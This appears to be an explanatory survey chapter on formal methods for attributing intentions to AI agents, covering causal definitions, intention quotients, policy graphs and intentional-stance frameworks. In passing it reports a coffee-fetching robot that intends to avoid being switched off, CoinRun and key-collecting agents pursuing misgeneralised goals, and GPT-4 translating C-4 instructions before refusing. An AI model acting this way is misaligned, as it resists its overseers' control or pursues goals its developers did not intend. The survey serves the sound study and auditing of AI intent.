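Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to that outcome and on to the agent's utility. Alice's car fails this condition because no path leads from it to Bob's utility. Ward and colleagues also prove that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the outcome intended. The diagram alone can therefore rule out an intention but cannot establish one. For example, the robot's battery cost lies on such a path, but the robot does not intend it.

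Everitt and colleagues found the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive if controlling a variable, separately from the other effects of its decision, would affect its utility. The incentive is a feature of optimal policies, whereas an intention depends on why the agent follows its policy.

Intermediate steps can satisfy the condition too. Another of Ward and colleagues' robots fetches coffee, which requires it to get beans, operate an espresso machine and avoid being switched off. If the beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip getting them, so it intends to get them. It intends to stay switched on for the same reason.

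This works only if the reference set contains a policy that skips the step and still completes the rest. The delivery robot looks in order to get a sensor reading, so the reading seems to be a clear case of a means. But a robot that enters blind would ignore a reading even if it had one, so its expected reward would remain 0 and the reading would not count as intended. Suppose we add the policy "don't look, but follow a reading if one appears, and otherwise enter left". With a reading guaranteed, that policy has an expected reward of 6, and the reading now counts as intended when the patient is on the right and the sensor is correct.

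The definition also counts both means and ends as intended. The difference between them matters in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest used up a key. When they tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing. If it had wanted keys only for opening chests, it should have stopped collecting them once it had enough.

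### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We cannot directly read a neural network's causal model or utility function, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the definition. It replaces clause 2 with the requirement that the agent changes its policy when we fix the outcomes.

They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds an optimal policy after every intervention and keeps its old policy only when that policy is strictly better. Fixing outcomes at the values they have under π does not change how good π is, so if an optimal agent switches to π′, π′ must have become at least as good as π, as clause 2 requires. Conversely, if π′ has become at least as good, the agent abandons π, because it would keep π only if π were strictly better.

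For reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues reinterpret the CoinRun experiments on goal misgeneralisation instead of running their own. They conclude that the agent that ran past the coin did not intend to get it, and that the agent trained with coins in varied places did. They acknowledge that it would be infeasible to check every minimal set of outcomes, and that the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

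A closer test than moving the coin would be to guarantee the agent the coin whatever it did and see whether it still ran to the end. The first agent's behaviour also depended partly on the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared such agents with a policy for which the coin was invisible, and the trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often.

It is also unclear what counts as changing a policy. A trained network has one policy, which determines what it does wherever the coin is, so its policy stays the same even when its actions change from level to level. If we guaranteed the delivery robot's usual rate of success, a robot with a frozen policy would go on looking, and the behavioural test would detect no intention to reach the patient. If we retrained the robot under the new conditions, it would learn to stop looking, and the test would detect the intention. So we again have to decide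 whether the system under investigation includes its training.

### The demonstrations with GPT-4

A language model can respond to a change in its prompt without retraining. Ward and colleagues gave scenarios to GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, then added text that made an outcome certain and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

In one scenario, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek medical help.

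They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if he had already suggested a banana, but continued if he had suggested an apple. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey", wrote that this was a step towards its goal, and then moved on to "banana". This fits the account of means, but they don't show what GPT-4 does when the user says "monkey" from the start.

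These are demonstrations, with one printed exchange for each condition and no success rates. Ward and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell whether a reply has meaningfully changed, and that subtle features of the prompt can affect replies.

Their last example shows why this matters. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the new sentence made it weigh avoiding harm above being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach him. Because the added sentence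 both named the explosive and said that the user could already make it, a prompt that mentioned C-4 without that claim would have been a useful control.

### Alternatives, variables and beliefs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that their results depend on the alternatives considered. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 in overheads, so he chooses the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth 9, so he seems not to intend to support the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would switch only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using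 a default action, or what society considers the moral choice, as the alternative, but they expect disagreements. Ward and colleagues keep the reference set of alternatives and give no general rule for choosing it.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In a version of the trolley problem, a woman diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, she counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if it has only a variable for his death, she counts as intending to kill him. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same two answers because it fixes variables in the same way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the model with one variable is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him, so the right model depends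 on how the agent thinks.

The agent's beliefs matter even more when they are false. In another story, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Nervous, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his own model the pedestrian was someone else. For this reason, Ward and colleagues apply their main definition to the agent's subjective model.

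If an investigator uses the true model instead of the robot's own, the robot with the rewired sensor appears to intend nothing. The sensor now points to the wrong room 80% of the time, so looking and following it is worth −8, while entering blind is worth 0. Entering blind is already better without fixing any outcomes, so no non-empty set of outcomes can be minimal. The robot still trusts its sensor, so in its own model following the sensor is worth 4, and the robot intends to reach the patient as before.

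Ward and colleagues address the problem of unknown beliefs by citing Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent that adapts nearly optimally to many interventions must encode an approximately correct causal model of its environment. If an agent is that adaptable, an observer can use the true model in place of the agent's own. But this substitution helps least with agents that cause harm because they are mistaken. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge it is unclear how far language models meet this condition of adaptability.

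*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead uses an MDP to represent what the agent knows, and examines the agent's behaviour without modelling its beliefs separately. It describes consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt "the road to hell".

The subjective definition also needs the agent's utility function. When we checked the delivery robot, we used its training reward, which assumes that the robot wants what its trainers rewarded. Turner disputes that assumption. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids questions about the agent's desires by assessing intent at the level of design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. But that reason belongs to the designers, and the agent may pursue a different goal.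 The people who trained the CoinRun agents wanted them to collect coins, but the agents ran past the coins.

The behavioural version needs no utility function, but Ward and colleagues accept that it covers a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room. Because it changes its behaviour once the outcome is secure, it might count as having intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues reply that ascribing intent is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent, but they do not specify how good the model has to be.

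## Measuring intention from a policy's behaviour

Investigators can also look for an intention by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian should make a collision nearly as likely as the situation allows, and a driver who wants to avoid her should make it nearly as unlikely as possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement that investigators can make with a record of a crash and a copy of the car's policy, without knowing the car's reward function.

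### The intention quotient

The investigator first models the surroundings as an MDP and names the set of states that count as the outcome, such as all collisions. For each state s in the record, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates three probabilities of ever reaching the outcome from s. P(s) is the probability if the agent follows its own policy, Pmax(s) is the highest probability any policy could achieve, and Pmin(s) is the lowest.

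If an agent knew everything about its surroundings and intended the outcome, P(s) would equal Pmax(s). Real agents fall short of this. *Towards Responsible AI*, the doctoral thesis in which Cano revised the method, gives three reasons: training may have stopped too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in an environment slightly different from the one it now faces. So instead of demanding the maximum, the method measures how close the policy comes to it, using the *intention quotient*:

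ρ(s) = (P(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

The quotient is 1 if no policy could make the outcome more likely and 0 if no policy could make it less likely. The denominator is called the *scope of agency*:

σ(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)

When a car is sliding on ice and will hit the pedestrian whatever it does, the scope is close to 0, so even a high quotient is weak evidence of intention.

For a sequence τ of n states, the scope is a plain average, while the quotient is an average weighted by scope:

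σ(τ) = (1/n) Σ σ(s)

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s) ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

Since σ(s)ρ(s) equals P(s) − Pmin(s), the weighted average compares how far the agent's policy raised the probability of the outcome above the minimum with the most that any policy could have raised it. The average gives little weight to moments when the agent could have changed that probability only slightly.

The investigator also sets three thresholds, one for the scope and two for the quotient. If the scope reaches its threshold, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result is inconclusive. The thesis suggests adapting the thresholds to the legal setting, since criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and civil courts often require much less.

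The investigator may exclude some policies from the comparison. For example, a car that never moves hits no one, so including it would lower Pmin and raise the quotient of every car that drives normally.

If the record is inconclusive, the investigator adds similar scenarios in batches and averages over all of them, until she reaches a verdict or the maximum number of scenarios. An expert can propose scenarios by asking, for example, what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A program can also generate them by varying chosen features of the situation or by searching for sequences of states close to the original. The thesis recommends keeping the sequence of events the same, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and varying background conditions, such as the size of a puddle. The generated sequences must still end in the outcome under investigation.

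### Three drivers at a crosswalk

In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states, and the car can brake, accelerate or coast. Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the scope, which the thesis describes as reasonable but arbitrary. They exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

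In the crash, the car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18. Different driving could have changed the probability of a collision by only 18 percentage points on average, so the record was inconclusive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the position of the slippery stretch, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck was there. The average scope rose to 0.33 with five added scenarios and 0.50 with twenty. With twenty, the quotient was 0.84, and these results were enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour.

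They also compared this car with two others in the same scene. The thesis explains how its author had designed each of them:

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian's position | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
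| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The three were almost impossible to tell apart in the original crash, but adding one scenario with a large scope separated them. The scope was generally large when the road was dry and the truck was gone.

The verdicts match the drivers' designs, but the demonstration used hand-written drivers and a hand-written crash, not agents that learned from reward. Cano acknowledges that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what the drivers intended. In both works, the formula for a collision covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along *either* axis of the map, which would include a car far down the road. Presumably it should require both.

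The thesis interprets middling quotients, like the reckless driver's, as a sign of negligence or recklessness, because a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is. The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so the cautious driver's quotient of 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian implies a quotient of 0.86 for missing her. The method therefore classifies a car's behaviour as non-intentional only if the car acts almost as if it were trying to avoid the collision. A car that is indifferent to pedestrians doesn't intend to hit them, but its behaviour may never meet that standard.

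### The robot's unlucky run

The delivery robot shows what happens when the agent cannot see the state. Suppose the patient is on the left, but the sensor wrongly indicates the right, and the robot follows the reading into the empty room. The robot makes two choices, one before it looks and one after it gets the reading. Once it has entered a room, the scope is 0, so we can leave out the final state.

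A policy in an MDP can respond to the full state, so the best policy for reaching the patient goes straight into the left room. Pmax is 1 and Pmin is 0 at both choices. Before looking, the robot's own policy reaches the patient with probability 0.8. After the wrong reading, it is certain to enter the empty room. This gives the first two rows of the table:

| Compared with policies that have | Outcome | Before looking | After the wrong reading | Average |
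|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true state | patient's room | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| the true state | empty room | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| only the robot's information | patient's room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the robot's information | empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first comparison, the robot's behaviour fits an intention to enter the empty room better than an intention to reach the patient. Both results are inconclusive under the thresholds from the crosswalk. An investigator who lowered the upper threshold to 0.6 would have evidence that the robot meant to go to the wrong room.

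Adding scenarios helps, but not reliably. Suppose an expert asks what the robot would have done if the sensor had been right. The added run still ends in the empty room, as the method requires, but the robot's policy would now have turned left, so the quotients for the empty room are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The two runs together average 0.35, which is still inconclusive. Weighting them by how often the sensor is right or wrong gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, which clears the robot. In the case study, however, Cano Córdoba and colleagues drew scenarios uniformly from ranges they had chosen, without weighting them by likelihood.

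The last two rows of the table compare the robot only with policies that have no more information than it does, and they use probabilities calculated from the robot's belief state instead of the true state. Both changes are needed. If we only exclude the better-informed policies, Pmax is still 1 when the patient is on the left, because a policy of always entering the left room uses no information and succeeds every time. Before the robot looks, the probability of reaching the patient is at most 0.8 and at least 0.2 for any policy with the robot's information. After the reading, the robot's belief that the patient is on the right is 0.8, so the limits are the same. The robot achieves 0.8 both times, which gives a quotient of 1 for the patient's room and 0 for the empty room. The scope is 0.6, so both results are conclusive even with the crosswalk thresholds.

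The verdict reverses because comparing the robot with fully informed policies makes its ignorance look like reluctance. After the wrong reading, a policy that knew where the patient was would turn left, but the robot turns right, as it would if it wanted to avoid the patient. Comparing the robot with policies that have the same information removes this effect and measures how well it used that information.

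Cano Córdoba and colleagues list partial observability and imprecise sensors among their reasons for using thresholds instead of requiring the best possible policy. A threshold allows for an agent that falls a little short, but after the wrong reading the robot's quotient for the patient's room is 0, which is below any useful threshold. They also call the lack of knowledge about the agent's beliefs an intrinsic limitation of studying policies in MDPs, which is partly why they claim to find only evidence of intentional behaviour, not intention itself. The crosswalk example may have the same problem. The only restriction they report on the comparison policies concerns needless stopping, so the best and worst drivers could still react to a pedestrian hidden behind the truck.

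Their main definitions cover policies without memory, but they say the definitions extend naturally to policies with memory. If the agent's memory can be in μ conditions, calculating P(s) takes μ times as much computation. Calculating Pmax and Pmin takes no more than before because, as the thesis notes, policies without memory can achieve both extremes. That holds when the comparison policies see the state. If we restrict them to the agent's observations, the best policy may need memory too, as in the tiger problem.

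### Mistaken beliefs, side effects and commitment

A score calculated from a belief state also depends on whose beliefs we use. The rewired sensor usually points to the wrong room, so a correct belief state would favour the other room. If we use those correct beliefs, a robot that still trusts its sensor scores 0 for the patient's room and 1 for the empty one. If we use the robot's own mistaken beliefs, the scores are reversed.

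The thesis gives a similar example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80 and accelerates to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. The quotient makes the car appear to be speeding intentionally in slow areas, although inspecting its beliefs might show that it was only trying to drive at the limit. Cano accepts this result. He argues that, to other people on the road, the fault is systematic and functionally equivalent to intentional speeding.

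That is a fair answer to how dangerous the car is, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues set out to tell intentional harm from negligence, and a misread sign looks like negligence. The two cars may also behave differently in some scenarios. If we replaced the 30 sign with a 40 sign, the car with faulty vision would presumably slow down to 40, while a car that intends to speed in slow areas would not.

The quotient also cannot separate aims from side effects. If the outcome is "using battery charge to look", the delivery robot's quotient and scope are both 1 at the start, because it always looks and could have chosen not to. By this measure, that is the strongest possible evidence that the robot intends to drain its battery, whereas the causal definition classed the battery use as a side effect. An investigator might correct this if she thought to add a scenario in which a nurse had already told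 the robot where to go and its policy could use that information. The robot would then skip the look, and its quotient for using the charge would fall to 0.

The original method did not define commitment, although Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested using the quotient to measure it. The thesis adds a definition inspired by Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence onward, its quotient stays above a high threshold whenever the outcome is still feasible and not yet practically certain. The definition uses true probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs about feasibility and success. As written, the condition is too easy to meet, because once a sequence reaches an outcome, the outcome is certain and the quotient no longer matters. Every agent would therefore count as committed, at the last moment, to whatever happened.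 The definition becomes informative if we ask how early the commitment began. If we compare it with fully informed policies, the robot on its unlucky run was committed to the empty room from the moment it received the wrong reading.

### Building a graph from observed behaviour

All of this requires a correct model of the environment and a policy that the model checker can use, so a neural network has to be translated first. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) avoids both requirements by using only records of what the agent did.

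The first step is to describe each recorded situation with a short list of facts, such as what the agent is holding and whether a pot is empty. Situations with the same list become one state. The next step is to count how often the agent visits each state, how often it takes each action there, and how often each action leads to each next state. These frequencies estimate P(s), P(a | s) and P(s′ | a, s). The result is a *policy graph*, with states as its nodes and the observed transitions as its arrows. Every number in the graph can be traced to particular observations.

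A person then proposes what the agent might want. Such a hypothesis, which they call a desire d, consists of a set of states and an action to perform in one of them, for example "interact with the serving counter while holding soup". The agent's intention to fulfil the desire, measured in state s, is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(sequence) × P(desired action | last state of the sequence)

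The sum covers every sequence of states and actions from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, provided the agent has not already fulfilled it on the way. Because these sequences may loop forever, the program works backwards from the desired states, passing probability back to earlier states until the amounts become negligible.

The user also chooses a *commitment threshold* C and ignores any intention whose value is below it. "Commitment" here refers to the sceptical user's standard of proof, not to whether the agent treats a matter as settled. Raising C increases *reliability*, the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the user has attributed it, but reduces *interpretability*, the proportion of time during which the agent has at least one attributed intention.

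### Cooks with and without intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. The agents must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and deliver it. Only delivery earns points. The researchers watched 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each and proposed three kinds of desire: to start filling an empty pot, to add onions to a pot already in use, and to serve soup.

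With C at 0.5, the best result came from an agent in a divided kitchen, where one agent has to pass ingredients to the other over a counter. This agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and the expected rate of fulfilment was 91%. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game. Some agents in the divided kitchen could not reach the pots or the serving counter, so none of the proposed desires applied to them and they had no attributed intentions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter.

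An agent that acted at random also had high reliability. In a few states, even random actions will eventually fulfil a desire, and the method then attributes an intention. The random agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in these states, so it can be identified by its low interpretability. But reliability alone evidently can't distinguish an agent that pursues an outcome from one that reaches it by chance.

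Researchers can also use the graph to explain single decisions. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent standing in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand. Its intention to serve is 0.505. It picks up the soup because doing so raises this value, and the graph shows the rest of the route to the serving counter. The value is low at first because the agent's partner, a program that imitates human players, is standing near the dishes and may be about to take one. If the partner takes a dish, it can get stuck holding it and stop cooking, so the agent often lets it serve instead. A threshold of 0.51 would have ruled out attributing an intention to serve to the agent.

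The number therefore depends on both what the agent is disposed to do and what its partner and the environment allow. For the robotic surgeon whose patient will probably die even with surgery, the intention to save the patient would be below 0.5, and if someone proposed the patient's death as a desire, the method would attribute that intention instead. The intention quotient handles this case better. No policy gives the patient a better chance than operating, so the surgeon's quotient is 1 for survival and 0 for death, although the small scope might leave the verdict inconclusive. A policy graph does not allow this correction because it contains no estimates for actions the agent never took in a given state, and so provides no best and worst policies to compare.

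Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend their attributions of intention as useful and testable, but do not claim to have found intentions inside the agents. They accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions. Their graphs have helped them find faults. In one game, an agent showed no intention between steps 200 and 280. Both pots held soup, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter and never passed it a dish. Later the agent stood next to the serving counter with soup in its hands and got stuck trying to pick up an onion. The graph had no entry for that situation because the agent had never been in it before.

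### Which facts the graph includes

The results depend on which facts describe a state. To check a graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build a second agent that chooses its actions with the frequencies the graph records, and compare its score with the original's. One agent in the divided kitchen scored 108 on average. With the simplest description, the reported loss was also 108, so the copy apparently scored nothing. When they added the partner's position to the description, the copy scored about as well as the original. Yet the interpretability and reliability measures hardly differed between the descriptions. A graph can therefore do well on both measures while missing something the agent needs to act.

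Adding detail that the agent can't observe, however, can make the attributions less sensible. Suppose we watch the delivery robot many times and record the patient's room as part of every state. After a wrong reading, the robot always enters the empty room, so with C at 0.5 we would attribute to it an intention to do so. We would make this attribution at one in ten of its choices, with a reliability of 100%. If we leave the patient's room out of the state until the robot has entered a room, its intention to reach the patient is 0.8 at every choice and its intention to enter the empty room is 0.2, too low to attribute. The less detailed graph gives the more sensible answer because it includes only what the robot can observe when it chooses. But to choose that graph, we had to know beforehand what the robot could observe.

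## Attributing beliefs and goals together when the agent cannot see the whole state

To infer the robot's goal, an investigator has to know what the robot can observe and also decide what it takes those observations to mean. Suppose the sensor points left and the robot enters the left room. The robot was probably trying to reach the patient if it believes the sensor is usually right, but to avoid the patient if it believes the sensor is usually wrong.

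An agent's goals are easier to infer from its actions when it sees the full state. If it enters a room in which it can see the patient, its choice cannot be explained by a belief that the room was empty. An agent with a partial view acts on its beliefs about what it cannot see, and the same action can serve opposite goals under opposite beliefs. Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) notes that this makes inference circular, because an observer must know the agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, and must know its preferences to infer its beliefs.

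### Beliefs that a machine's states could stand for

Biehl and Virgo deal with the circularity by attributing beliefs and a goal together. They start with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next internal state from the current state and input. Another rule, ω, assigns an output to each internal state. The digital computers that control most artificial agents fit this description, which does not yet include beliefs, goals or an outside world.

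An interpretation adds a POMDP in which the machine's outputs are the actions and its inputs are the observations. It also adds a map ψ from internal states to beliefs, where ψ(h | m) is the probability that a machine in internal state m assigns to the hidden state h. The interpretation must meet two conditions.

The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. If the machine is in state m, receives input i and moves to state m′, then

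ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Pr(i | m)

Here κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability, according to the POMDP, that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. The sum runs over the old hidden states h, and Pr(i | m) is the total probability of the input under the old belief. This is the usual belief update, used here to restrict which beliefs we may attribute to the machine. The equation must hold for every internal state the machine might enter next, but it does not apply to inputs that have probability zero under the interpretation.

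The outputs must also be optimal:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

That is, in every internal state the machine does what an optimal policy π* for the POMDP would do with the corresponding belief.

The delivery robot needs only three internal states before it enters a room, "ready", "seen left" and "seen right". In these states it looks, enters the left room and enters the right room, respectively. Let ψ map these states to beliefs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 that the patient is on the left. Bayes' rule updates 0.5 to 0.8 after a left reading and to 0.2 after a right one, and each action is the best one for the corresponding belief. The robot therefore qualifies, although it stores no probabilities. The counter that solves the tiger problem also qualifies, because the correct belief there depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other.

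Biehl and Virgo give a less obvious example, built from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and its update formulas do not look like probability theory. From state 0, for instance, the input 1 takes it to 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. Now read the number as the probability of hidden state 1. At 0 the machine is sure of hidden state 2, and its action leads to either hidden state with probability 0.5. The input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2, so the new belief in hidden state 1 should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, as the formula gives. The outputs follow Sondik's optimal rule. (The published table calls the payoffs rewards, but the rule is optimal only if they are costs, as in Sondik's problem.)

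The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. Whether an interpretation fits depends only on the machine, not its surroundings. Rewiring the delivery robot's sensor leaves its internal states and rules unchanged, so every interpretation that fitted before still fits. We can still say that the robot assigns the left room a probability of 0.8 after a left reading, although the correct figure is now 0.2. This helps an investigator who suspects that a car hit someone because it had false beliefs about the road, but it also lets her attribute any false belief that makes the car's behaviour optimal. Biehl and Virgo even allow a machine without outputs to have an interpretation in which its internal states influence the hidden world.

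However, the definition requires beliefs to be updated exactly by Bayes' rule. In the harder version of the tiger problem, the agent should wait for a lead of five growls. If its counter stops at three, another growl from the same side leaves the counter unchanged, although Bayes' rule requires a stronger belief. No map from counter values to beliefs can therefore satisfy the definition for that problem. Biehl and Virgo leave out approximate inference to keep the definition simple. A trained network may track the right beliefs only roughly, and then the definition doesn't apply to it, however small the errors are. Using the definition on such a network would require adding a tolerance for error and justifying its size.

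The definition is strict about updating but very permissive about goals. Any machine whose current state and input fully determine its next state can meet both conditions. This happens if the hidden state of the "world" is a copy of the machine's internal state, the machine is certain of that state, and the reward is 1 whenever the machine does what it does anyway. A constant reward is even less of a goal, but the machine's outputs still count as optimal because every policy does.

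### Which behaviours have an interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may take an "intentional stance" towards a system, predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues give a formal version that ignores the system's internal states. They assume an observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and ask which combinations of belief and goal would make this behaviour ideal.

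A teleo-environment is an imagined environment that represents both what a system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to do. It receives the system's actions and returns observations, and at each step it may also produce a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in it.

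Every system has at least one such interpretation. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo define a "doom" environment in which every policy succeeds with probability 0. Since no policy does better than any other, all of them are optimal. An observer may therefore treat the delivery robot, a thermostat or a machine that tosses coins as an ideally rational agent in a hopeless situation.

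We might try to exclude such cases by requiring an environment in which the observed policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well and the mixture cannot be the only optimal policy. For a deterministic policy, they build an environment in which any departure from that policy makes success impossible. The delivery robot's environment would keep success possible only while the robot looks first and then enters the indicated room. Success must also never be certain, because a robot that was sure it had succeeded could do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success.

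Any deterministic device is the unique best way to reach some goal, so this property does not distinguish agents from other devices. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau, McGill and Legg, who try to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues used that approach to define goal misgeneralisation. The approach can still give an answer if the investigator fixes in advance which goals and mechanical rules to consider, but the answer then depends on those lists. McGregor and colleagues admit that it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain an agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Their framework does not rank the permissible attributions, and they suspect that a ranking will have to account for agents' limited resources.

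In this framework, how an agent's beliefs change also depends on its goal. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it has. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If that step succeeded, action A would bring another success, but if it failed, only action B can help. Updating on the agent's observations alone gives a probability of 0.9 to the case that favours A. The agent should still choose B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always interpret an optimal agent as updating by Bayes' rule if we let it also assume, at each step, that it has not yet succeeded. We can also describe the same behaviour with ordinary updating if we attribute to the agent a slightly different environment, in which success occurs at most once.

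Limited memory can make it impossible to attribute both beliefs and goals to an agent. For example, an agent might have to perform a special action first and then repeat whichever of two signals it has just received. With only two memory states, it cannot reliably produce three different actions, so the best two-state policy repeats only one of the signals. After the first step, a policy that nearly always repeated both would do better, so the agent's policy is no longer the best one for its updated environment. McGregor and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that a policy can be the best of its kind without having beliefs that update in the required way. Trained networks always have limited memory, which is a further reason not to expect them to fit this description well.

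### Rival readings of the delivery robot

The trivial interpretations look harmless because nobody would propose them. The delivery robot also has rival interpretations that an investigator might take seriously.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 6 for entering the room that the sensor indicated and nothing for entering any other, and looking still reduces its reward by 2. Looking and following the sensor is still the best policy, and its expected reward is still 4, because 6 is the average of +10 and −10 for a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The robot's choices therefore don't show whether it is trying to reach the patient or to go where the sensor points.

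Suppose instead that the robot wants the *empty* room, with a reward of +10 for entering it and −10 for entering the patient's, and believes the sensor is right only 20% of the time. When the sensor points left, the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the patient is on the right, so it enters the left room, expecting it to be empty. The table gives the value of three policies under each interpretation, and is followed by a test that distinguishes the interpretations.

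| The robot wants | It believes the sensor is right | Look and follow | Enter without looking | Look and go against | If a nurse it trusts names the patient's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient's room | 80% of the time | 4 | 0 | −8 | enters that room without looking |
| the indicated room | any figure | 4 | 0 | −2 | looks and follows the sensor |
| the empty room | 20% of the time | 4 | 0 | −8 | enters the other room without looking |
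| nothing (constant reward of 0) | any figure | 0 | 0 | 0 | may do anything |

The nurse's report works as a test because it gives the robot the patient's location without using the sensor. The test requires a policy that can already take her report into account. If we retrained the robot to respond to her, we could not tell whether it already had the goal we were testing for, since the new training might have given it that goal.

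We could also change the robot's belief about the sensor by giving it a series of checked readings. If it learned from them that the sensor is right 80% of the time, a robot that wanted the empty room would start going against the sensor, while a robot that wanted the patient would carry on as before. But a robot that was certain of the 20% figure would never learn otherwise, because Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 1.

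Neither test completely separates the robot's beliefs from its goals. If the robot goes where the nurse directs it, it could still want the empty room and believe that nurses always name the wrong one. This alternative reading is the original POMDP with the names of its two hidden states swapped. If we swap the names everywhere, including in the robot's beliefs about nurses, the two readings predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment. To choose between them, we have to assume something about the robot's beliefs, for example that a robot trained among truthful nurses expects nurses to be truthful. That assumption is sensible, but we cannot establish it from the robot's behaviour.

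### Inferring a reward when the environment is known

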